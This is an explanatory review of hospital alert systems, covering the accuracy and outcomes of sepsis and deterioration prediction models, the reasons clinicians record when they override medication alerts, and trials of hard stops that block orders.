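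The hospital then chooses a threshold above which the score produces an alert. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will become ill, but it also flags more who won't. Changing the threshold does not improve the score's ability to distinguish the two groups, which researchers measure with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a sepsis score, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

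Hospitals also need a rule for repeat alerts, because a sick patient's score can stay above the threshold for days. A system described by DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, checks each patient every 20 minutes and pages staff if the risk is too high, then silences further alerts about that patient for six hours. Silencing reduces the number of alerts, but it doesn't increase the proportion of flagged patients who are ill.

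### The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model

Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients other than those used to develop the model. (Adrian Wong, who led the Boston studies of medication overrides, is a different researcher.) They examined 38,455 hospital stays and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

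| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and its specificity was 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) then gives:

(0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934] ≈ 12%

About seven in eight flagged patients did not have sepsis. Even if the model had caught every case with the same specificity, its positive predictive value would have been only 29%.

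Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and clinicians would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of them. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, clinicians who reassessed patients whenever the score passed the threshold would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

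Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which would increase false positives. A higher threshold would have produced fewer of them, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more.

Some of the model's data may also have reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis, as the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggests in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024). Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so a model that uses this information can look accurate without giving an early warning. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The commentary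 presents the 87% as the share of high-risk patients identified, but the model missed two-thirds of cases, so that cannot be right. The numbers look like AUROCs, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

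| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | PPV | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The new version is better. At the same sensitivity, the original had a PPV of 7% to 14%. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it fell only slightly on data from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test for poor circulation).

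Base rates still limit the model's PPV. Its specificity was much higher at MetroHealth than in Oregon, yet a smaller share of the patients it flagged had sepsis, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

The 60% sensitivity excludes some of the fastest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%.

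The PPVs also count patients rather than alerts. A patient who develops sepsis on the fifth day counts as a success even if the score first crossed the threshold on the second day. The last column of the table is closer to what staff would experience without a silencing rule. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap between patient-level and alert-level results in another test of the new version. Of the patients the model flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, but only about 4% of its individual alerts were correct.

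### Alerts sent to ward staff

So many false alarms give clinicians good reason to stop responding to alerts. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the commentary that reported the model's declining accuracy.

Accurate alerts can also fail to improve patient outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial by Bailey and others, published in 2013, with 19,116 patients at one American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but sending them to the ward's nurse manager changed neither outcome.

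Clinicians respond much more often to TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient visits at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

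The 38% is not directly comparable with the Epic model's PPV because it depends on the judgment of clinicians who had seen the alert, some of whom may have confirmed sepsis because of it. Still, a clinician who opens TREWS can expect to find a real case far more often than one time in eight, which is a reason to keep opening it.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports a study of TREWS by Adams and others that covered more than 590,000 patient visits. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The commentary on the Epic model calls this a trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to get a quick response. A well-staffed ward is likely to answer alerts faster and give better care in other ways. Clinicians may also respond more slowly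 to patients with several illnesses that make sepsis harder to recognise, and these patients are more likely to die anyway.

A 2026 study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, has the same weakness. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours, and the researchers used the rest as the comparison group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the patients who were reassessed or treated (about 15) and 2.07% of the comparison group (about 31). But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would apparently have counted in the comparison group. This could make even useless alerts seem to prevent cardiac arrests, and adjusting for how ill the patients were does not remove the bias.

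### The SCREEN trial

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem by randomising wards. The trial, SCREEN, ran in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. At first, every ward had a qSOFA alert running in shadow mode, logged by the software but not shown to anyone. The researchers then made the alerts visible in five wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them (a stepped-wedge design).

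The alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's medical team. The bedside nurse and a physician both had to acknowledge it, according to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. Acknowledging an alert did not commit anyone to treating the patient. Critical Care Reviews reports acknowledgement rates of 73% for nurses and 72% for physicians in wards with visible alerts.

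After statistical adjustment, patients in wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). However, the unadjusted death rates were almost the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without. Patients in the alert group were generally admitted later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the other patients, and more had weakened immune systems. The unadjusted comparison is therefore biased against the alerts, but the estimated benefit depends on how accurately a statistical model corrected for these differences.

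The adjusted reduction in deaths seems large for the amount of extra treatment. Critical Care Reviews gives the number needed to screen to prevent one death as 206, which implies about 143 deaths prevented among the 29,442 patients in the alert group. Among patients who triggered an alert, there were roughly 330 more orders for intravenous fluids and 170 more lactate tests within 12 hours than expected from the rates in the other group. About 370 more patients received new antibiotics during their stay. One death prevented for every two or three extra fluid orders is hard to believe unless the alerts also improved care in ways the trial did not record. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* suggests that nurses and doctors may have communicated better after an alert.

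The trial also found possible harms. With visible alerts, the odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 20% higher, and the odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which antibiotics can promote, were 30% higher. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest also increased, although this may not reflect more arrests.

A smaller randomised trial in Thailand showed that a machine-learning alert can speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care.

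In studies without random assignment, a general improvement in care can look like an effect of the alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined four groups of English hospitals, one of which had introduced electronic records but no sepsis screening tool. Without adjustment for existing trends, the odds of death fell by 5% to 12%. After adjustment, mortality fell significantly in two of the three groups that had introduced a tool. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death, but existing trends may also exaggerate this benefit.

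### Nurses' concerns and kidney injury

The Epic model's use of doctors' suspicions was a weakness because doctors already had that information. The CONCERN system deliberately uses nurses' suspicions, which doctors may not know about. Its trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, describes how the software searches nursing records for patterns that suggest a nurse is watching a patient more closely. A worried nurse might, for example, measure a patient's blood pressure more often than the schedule requires.

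In a trial published in 2025, Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue usual care for a year, covering about 60,900 hospital stays. The risk of death at any given time was 36% lower in the units with CONCERN, and patients went home sooner. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, which could mean that staff were moving patients before it was too late. The trial compared the two groups over the same period, so its result depends less on correcting for time trends than SCREEN's does.

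An alert about acute kidney injury did not improve patients' outcomes. Wilson and colleagues (2021) studied 6,030 patients at six hospitals in one American health system and showed doctors a pop-up alert for about half of them, chosen at random. Within two weeks, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of the other patients. The trial randomised individual patients within each hospital, so differences in staffing or in how sick the patients were cannot easily explain this gap. Chance might explain it, because these hospitals contributed only 765 patients. The alerts changed some aspects of care, but those changes did not appear to account for the difference in deaths. Kidney injury has many causes and no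 single treatment, so an alert may prompt doctors to act without showing which action would help.

### Sending alerts to a second team

Some hospitals send alerts to people other than the ward staff. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health organisation, specially trained nurses review deterioration alerts remotely. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked at 19 hospitals in Northern California.

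The software calculated each patient's risk every hour and issued an alert when the chance of deterioration within 12 hours reached 8%. At this threshold, it identified 49% of deteriorating patients and produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients. The alerts went to a remote nurse, and ward staff did not see them. The remote nurse reviewed the patient's chart, then contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. The doctor could then start urgent treatment, move the patient to intensive care or arrange palliative care. The remote nurses kept monitoring the patient and checked that staff completed the agreed steps.

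The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert led to this response with 28,462 stays from before the programme started in which the software would have issued an alert. Mortality within 30 days was 15.8% with the programme and 20.4% without it. Adjustment reduced the relative difference from 23% to 16%, which is still substantial. Patients who never reached the alert threshold fared no worse with the programme in place, so there was no sign that it drew attention away from them.

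Only the first three hospitals started in random order. The other 16 followed a schedule based on geography and the availability of staff to set up the programme. The hospitals kept rapid response nurses on duty around the clock without assigning them regular patients, so the benefit might come partly from having an experienced nurse free to help. The researchers found no consistent changes in treatment that would explain the benefit, and they could not rule out a general change in hospital culture.

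At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, the software messages the rapid response team's phones directly, without a remote nurse, when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index reaches 60. The team's members are trained in critical care. The group chose to alert them rather than the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor to avoid delays and extra administrative work, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review. The software sends no message about patients who are already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who have had a sepsis alert or a team visit within six hours, according to Pennic (2026), *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

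Nahass and colleagues evaluated the programme in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that the in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% afterwards. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the automatic messages had an effect, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" it. The unadjusted odds of death fell by about 24% and the adjusted odds by 18%, so some of the decline apparently came from differences between the patients in the two periods. If the programme led to more conversations about hospice care, some patients may also have died elsewhere instead of in the hospital. The researchers credit training, greater awareness and both kinds of alert together, and the senior author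 attributes the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

That explanation is plausible because Epic's algorithm is itself unremarkable. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores in 362,926 patient visits and found that Epic's index was less accurate than NEWS, a score that nurses can calculate by hand. At its high-risk threshold, Epic's index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight hours for NEWS and eleven for eCART, a machine-learning model.

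Automatic notification of response teams predates these programmes. A 2014 randomised trial by Kollef and others, cited by Escobar and colleagues, sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team and found shorter hospital stays but no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed a moderate benefit. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reported that deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263 after a British hospital introduced automatic notification, but this was another before-and-after study.

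A more rigorous alternative, regression discontinuity, compares patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an Epic Deterioration Index alert prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The study found that the alert lowered the risk of an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points, though this result applies mainly to patients near the threshold.

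In this study, an escalation meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, so fewer rapid response calls counted as a benefit. The New Jersey programme, however, was supposed to work partly by increasing these calls. The number of calls alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a deterioration alert helps patients.

### Who may dismiss the alert

The systems differ in who can decide that an alert needs no action, and at what point.

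| System | Who can dismiss the alert, and when | How researchers formed the groups | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Ward clinicians, after an evaluation or by leaving it unanswered | By speed of response, not random | 3.3 percentage points lower after a quick response |
| SCREEN | Bedside nurse and physician, after acknowledging it | Wards started in random order | 15% lower risk after adjustment, no difference before |
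| CONCERN | Ward clinicians, at any time | Units assigned at random | 36% lower risk at any given time |
| Kidney-injury alert | The patient's doctors, when the pop-up appears | Patients assigned at random | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurse after reading the chart, then the response nurse and doctor | Hospitals started in a mostly non-random order | 16% lower risk |
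| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team, after receiving the message | Before and after the programme | 18% lower odds |

The table does not show that alerts work better when they go to a second team instead of ward staff. Of the randomised trials, CONCERN had the largest reduction in deaths, and it left the decision with ward staff. None of these studies sent alerts from the same model to different recipients, so they can't separate the effect of the recipient from the effects of the model, the training and the extra staff.

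Someone who screens the alerts first will sometimes dismiss a correct one. *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* describes a study of 84 patients aged 70 or over in which a senior doctor had to confirm each sepsis alert. Confirmation raised specificity from 78% to 97.6% but lowered sensitivity from 33.3% to 10.7%, because the doctors rejected about two-thirds of the correct alerts. The study was very small, and Kaiser's nurses had more time and better information than a busy emergency doctor. But a hospital that screens alerts would still need to follow the patients whose alerts the screeners dismissed, since ward staff would never see those alerts.

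## The reasons clinicians record when they override

When an order entry system asks why a clinician overrode an alert, the answer may be a coded choice from a menu, free text or both, and it may be mandatory or optional. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, list several motives for asking. A recorded reason might show in a lawsuit that the doctor knew of the risk, save the pharmacist a phone call, make the doctor reconsider the order, or help the hospital find alerts that need fixing. The evidence is best for its use in finding alerts to fix.

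### Menus and free text

Wright and colleagues studied drug interaction alerts at ten American health care organisations, where clinicians overrode 2.8 million of these alerts in 2016. The menus of override reasons offered between 3 and 100 choices. The researchers classed 89 of the 177 reasons across all the menus as unrelated to drug interactions, including "patient is NOT pregnant". Many sites used one list for every type of medication alert, in some cases because their software did not allow separate lists.

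Two of the ten sites required a reason for every override. At the other eight, clinicians gave a reason for 37% of overrides overall, with rates at individual sites ranging from 8% to 82%.

A badly worded menu can make the recorded reasons useless. At the two Riyadh hospitals that Alsaidan and colleagues studied, physicians chose "physician approved override" for 43% of 4.2 million overrides and "no overridden reason selected" for another 38%. Nearly all the other options recorded only that a physician or pharmacist had reviewed, addressed or approved something, and none let a physician record that the patient had taken both drugs for years.

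Free text lets clinicians give reasons that a menu omits, but it also lets them enter nothing meaningful. Of the 13,461 free-text entries in Riyadh, 68% were meaningless strings such as "CCCC". *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues, 2007) examined a year of overrides at six US veterans' hospitals. Prescribers had to type a reason when they overrode an alert classed as critical, but the software apparently accepted a space or a press of the enter key, and 53% of the answers were blank.

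Pharmacists on the research team rated only 20% of the answers to critical alerts as useful for checking the order, and only about 43% of the answers that contained a reason. They were fairly strict, and did not count "Patient has been taking combination" as useful unless the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated it, because a pharmacist would still have had to call and ask.

Menus may elicit better reasons than free text. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 20 prescribers try a menu in place of free text in a simulated ordering system, and the reasons they gave were more often clinically appropriate. But a menu can also suggest an acceptable reason to a prescriber who had none in mind, and a simulation has no later patient care to show whether the prescriber meant it.

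### The most common answers

The table compares the reasons for overriding interaction alerts in three studies. The American percentages are shares of recorded reasons only, whereas the other two columns cover all the overrides studied. The Boston figures come from Slight and colleagues' study of primary care clinicians who often overrode alerts, and the Medina figures come from Alanazi and colleagues.

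| Reason | Ten American sites, 2016 | Boston, 2009–2011 | Medina, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Dose adjusted, or will be | 5% | 17% | 27% |
| Patient has tolerated the combination | 6% | 16% | 26% |
| Alert not clinically significant | 20% | Not on the menu | Not listed |
| Benefit outweighs risk, or no alternative | 18% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
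| No reason, or "other" without explanation | Left out | 16% | 13% |

The American column mostly reflects one organisation. A single site that required a reason for every override supplied two-thirds of the two million entries.

The reasons clinicians record also depend on the options they are given. In Boston, prescribers who thought an alert was wrong or trivial had no option for saying so, and had to choose "other" or something that sounded more cooperative, such as "will monitor as recommended". Nine of the ten American sites offered at least one reason of the "not clinically significant" kind, and clinicians used those reasons for a fifth of their answers. Some Boston prescribers who said they would monitor may therefore have disagreed with the alert.

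Alanazi and colleagues conclude from their figures that physicians were ready to deal with the consequences of about 58% of the alerts. They did not check whether any physicians carried out the monitoring or changed the dose.

Doctors also commonly promise to act later when they override other types of alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied blood pressure prompts for patients with kidney disease. In 661 of the 742 overrides (89%), the doctor promised to do something later, such as repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. The prompt appeared when the doctor opened the chart, often before the examination had begun, so postponing the decision was reasonable. Doctors could also avoid giving a reason by asking for a reminder at the next visit, and in a tenth of those cases they postponed the decision again.

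### Checking the reasons against the chart

Slight and colleagues checked whether prescribers followed through on the reasons they recorded. In 121 of the overrides that the study's panel judged appropriate, the prescriber had said they would monitor the patient. The researchers looked for an order for the relevant test within a set period, which ranged from three days for methotrexate, a drug that can suppress the bone marrow, to 12 weeks for the muscle enzyme that can reveal statin damage. They found an order in 43 of the 121 cases (36%).

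| Recorded reason | What the researchers looked for | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The test ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The dose changed, or monitoring done and the dose changed if necessary | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug for it to build up fully | 63 of 78 (81%) |

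Statements about the past were thus more reliable than promises, although they also faced an easier test. Time on both drugs shows that the patient had taken the combination, but not that it had caused no trouble. (The paper's abstract says that there was no evidence to confirm the 78 claims of prior use, which contradicts its own results.)

The 36% may understate how often doctors were sincere. A doctor might have ordered a test shortly before the alert or asked the patient about symptoms by phone. In a hospital study, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, surveyed prescribers said they overrode some alerts because monitoring was already in place, and this agreed with the researchers' analysis of the overrides. But the Boston researchers checked only whether somebody had ordered the test, not whether the patient had it or anyone acted on the result.

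Staff physicians, the more experienced group, carried out the action implied by their override reason in about 47% of cases, compared with about 75% for the other prescribers. The researchers did not adjust this comparison for differences in patients or drugs.

Some clinicians may click the first item on the menu. Wright and colleagues think this likely, but they had no information about how the menus looked on screen. "Will monitor" is the first option in Slight and colleagues' description of the Boston menu and was also the most popular, either because prescribers clicked without reading or because monitoring was usually the right response. A hospital could test this by shuffling the order of the menu, but none of these studies did so.

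There is better evidence that some answers are careless. At the ten American sites, clinicians chose reasons unrelated to drug interactions 84,911 times, which was 4% of recorded reasons. The true share of careless answers is probably higher, because a plausible reason clicked at random looks the same as one chosen carefully.

### "Inaccurate warning" in intensive care

A hospital trying to find bad alerts might start with the overrides where clinicians recorded that the alert was wrong. Rehr, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides*, tested this approach in six intensive care units at a large teaching hospital. The menu of override reasons was optional and listed up to six, including "inaccurate warning".

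Clinicians gave this reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides (1%), and only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts used it. Those 22 seem to have chosen it deliberately, since even the most frequent user gave it for only 39% of his or her overrides. Two reviewers examined the 93 cases that involved dose, allergy or interaction alerts and judged 61 of the overrides (66%) appropriate.

The label was reliable for allergy alerts. Reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 overrides, 30 of them because the patient had tolerated the drug since the reaction. Other overridden alerts came from errors in the record. Staff had entered one patient's seafood allergy as an iodine allergy, which set off an alert for the heart drug amiodarone because it contains iodine. Reviewers also agreed with 21 of 30 dose overrides. Some of these alerts did not account for the patient being on dialysis, which changes the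 right dose.

Reviewers agreed with none of the 15 interaction overrides. Most of these concerned pairs of drugs that prolong the QT interval, and the clinicians may have meant that the risk was small in a patient on continuous heart monitoring. But the reviewers considered an override inappropriate if the pair put the patient at any risk of the harm. Hardly any interaction alert could be inaccurate by that standard, so the result mainly shows that clinicians and reviewers used "inaccurate" differently.

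Clinicians corrected the allergy list after only one of the 48 allergy overrides. The hospital's previous system offered to delete the allergy as soon as a clinician recorded that the patient did not have it. In the replacement system, clinicians had to delete the allergy separately. Earlier research found that clinicians removed as many as 17% of the allergies that triggered alerts.

### Irritated comments that exposed broken alerts

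Free-text comments have been more useful for finding faults. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reading overrides noticed that some comments sounded angry, and several of the alerts that provoked them turned out to be broken. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then searched systematically for similar faults in advisory rules, such as reminders to order a blood test or start a recommended drug.

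Over nearly two years, 282 rules fired, and 120 of them received at least ten comments. For each of these 120, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The team classed 62 rules as broken and another 13 as needing improvement because they did not account for an important fact in the chart. Together, these were 27% of the 282 rules.

One rule warned that a patient taking the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or had not had a recent potassium test. Doctors complained that the patients' potassium was normal. The rule misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed" for a spoiled blood sample, instead of a number. Fixing it cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta-blocker for patients who were already taking one, carvedilol. One doctor wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The rule did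 not count carvedilol as a beta-blocker because the drug database put it in a separate class.

The team also tested three ways to decide which rules to investigate first. A random choice of 20 of the 120 rules would include 12 or 13 faulty ones.

| How the team ranked the rules | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments containing words or punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance | 16 |
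| Share of comments flagged by a simple text classifier | 17 |

The number of comments alone did not show whether an alert was broken, presumably because people also comment on alerts that work. The classifier did slightly better than the word list but needed a person to label about 1,200 comments first. Partners uses neither to filter comments. It now sends the staff who maintain the alerts a daily email with every comment from the previous 24 hours, and uses the word list only to highlight the irritated ones.

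The study counted a rule as broken if even one alert contradicted the rule's stated logic, so some of the 62 rules may have worked properly most of the time. However, the team did not examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and this method cannot find rules that fail to fire when they should. Comments can reveal a rule that has misfired steadily since its first day, which a hospital would miss if it looked only for sudden changes in the number of alerts.

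### What the extra click buys

If each coded reason takes three seconds to record, clinicians at the American site with the most overrides would have spent about 1,100 hours recording 1.3 million reasons in 2016. If each free-text comment at Partners took ten seconds, clinicians there would have spent about 100 hours writing 36,369 comments, not counting the reviewers' time. Reviewers used those comments to find 75 faulty rules, and fixing the digoxin rule alone spared doctors about 500 alerts a week.

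A hospital can also use coded reasons to improve its alerts, for instance by finding which ones clinicians most often call insignificant. It does not need a reason for every override to do this. If the large site had asked for a reason at a random one in 20 overrides, it would still have collected about 67,000.

Requiring a reason for each override would be more useful if it made clinicians reconsider. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles and found no sign that prescribers followed alerts more often when they had to give a reason for overriding them. This is weak evidence, since the systems differed in many other ways. The review did not count a promise to monitor as following the alert, because Slight and colleagues had shown that clinicians often did not do the monitoring they promised.

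Clinicians are under little pressure when they enter a private code, because nobody is likely to question the answer. Choosing "will monitor" closes the alert as quickly as any other option, and in most systems it does not order a test or remind anyone to order one. Some clinicians at the American sites chose "defer to pharmacist" for orders they had placed themselves, and the software did not necessarily notify a pharmacist.

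At the veterans' hospitals, prescribers left half of the answers blank even though the reasons went to the pharmacist who checked the order. The researchers suspect that pharmacists let many of the orders through because they did not want to raise concerns too often. Prescribers may feel more pressure to give a reason if colleagues can see it in the patient's record.

Wright and colleagues recommend letting doctors act on a promise to monitor from within the alert, for example by ordering the clotting test for a patient on warfarin. This should help doctors who forget, but it may not be enough. The Boston system already let prescribers order follow-up tests during the alert, and most promised monitoring still did not happen. The blood pressure prompt came with a blood test already selected, and doctors signed the order from within the alert only about 9% of the time.

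## Hard stops that block an order

A hard stop is the most direct remedy for ignored alerts because clinicians cannot click past it. Hard stops usually change what clinicians order more than soft stops do, but few studies have tested whether they improve patient outcomes. A hard stop can also keep patients from getting treatment they need.

### Kinds of block

Clinicians cannot override the strictest hard stops. *Evaluation of the effect of refined management of prospective prescription review rules* (Pan, Lu and Yan, 2026) describes one at a hospital affiliated with Ningbo University in China. The software refuses any antibiotic prescription it classes as contraindicated, and the doctor must change the prescription and cannot appeal. Laboratories also use absolute blocks to retire obsolete tests. CLN's *Focus on Laboratory Stewardship* recommends keeping a blocked test on the ordering menu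 for a while, so that doctors who pick it see a message instead of finding it missing.

Other hard stops let a pharmacist or senior colleague approve the order. In Ningbo, a prescription that the software classes as "not recommended" goes to a pharmacist along with the doctor's justification. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* describes a similar step for children's medicines, in which a pharmacist who rejects an order must give a reason.

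A block can also lift once the clinician enters missing information. *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing* (Wang, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) describes a block on tests for *C. difficile*, a gut infection, that required clinicians to confirm at least three loose stools in 24 hours. No one else has to approve the order, so this kind of block works only if clinicians enter accurate information.

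### The Philadelphia trial

In 2010 Brian Strom and others at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomised trial of a hard stop on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Septra. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of the very few interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine.

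The trial randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, at two hospitals to either the block or usual care, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn about the combination. The block appeared when a clinician ordered both drugs at once or ordered one for a patient already on the other. The combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, according to the block's wording as given in Strom and Schinnar's *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (2011).

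The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could still get past it by phoning the pharmacist or recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert it had triggered. For the usual-care group, the researchers counted the orders that would have triggered an alert.

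| | Block | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 985 | 986 |
| Patients whose orders met the rule | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The response was best in the first three months and then declined steadily, so even a block can become less effective, although the groups still differed at the end.

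The ten-minute measure is a poor guide to safety. In the usual-care group, a pharmacist's call to a clinician after 15 minutes came too late to count. In the group with the block, a doctor who gave up on a drug that the patient needed counted as a success, and a clinician who obeyed the message by stopping the antibiotic and then ordered warfarin again may have counted as a failure. Warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 reorders in that group, according to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*.

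That last problem occurred in four patients, about one in 13 of those whose orders met the rule. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as preventive treatment. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The researchers looked only for delays that the block had probably or definitely caused, so there is no rate for usual care for comparison. They found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

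The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the block would work that denying it to the control group might be unethical. It approved the trial only with monthly monitoring. After the four delays, the board ended the trial on February 13, 2007, about three weeks early. The hospitals went on using pharmacists' phone calls. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and for some, such as patients with HIV, this was the right treatment.

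The trial is good evidence that a block can delay treatment, but not that it does more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar write that weighing the harms against the benefits would have required searching for bleeding in the records of patients who received both drugs.

### Effects on orders and on patients

A 2018 systematic review by Powers and others at Yale, summarised in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, covered 32 articles on hard stops. Of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered, 11 found an improvement, but only half of the studies that measured patients' health did. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops. Three favoured the hard stop, and none compared rates of adverse events.

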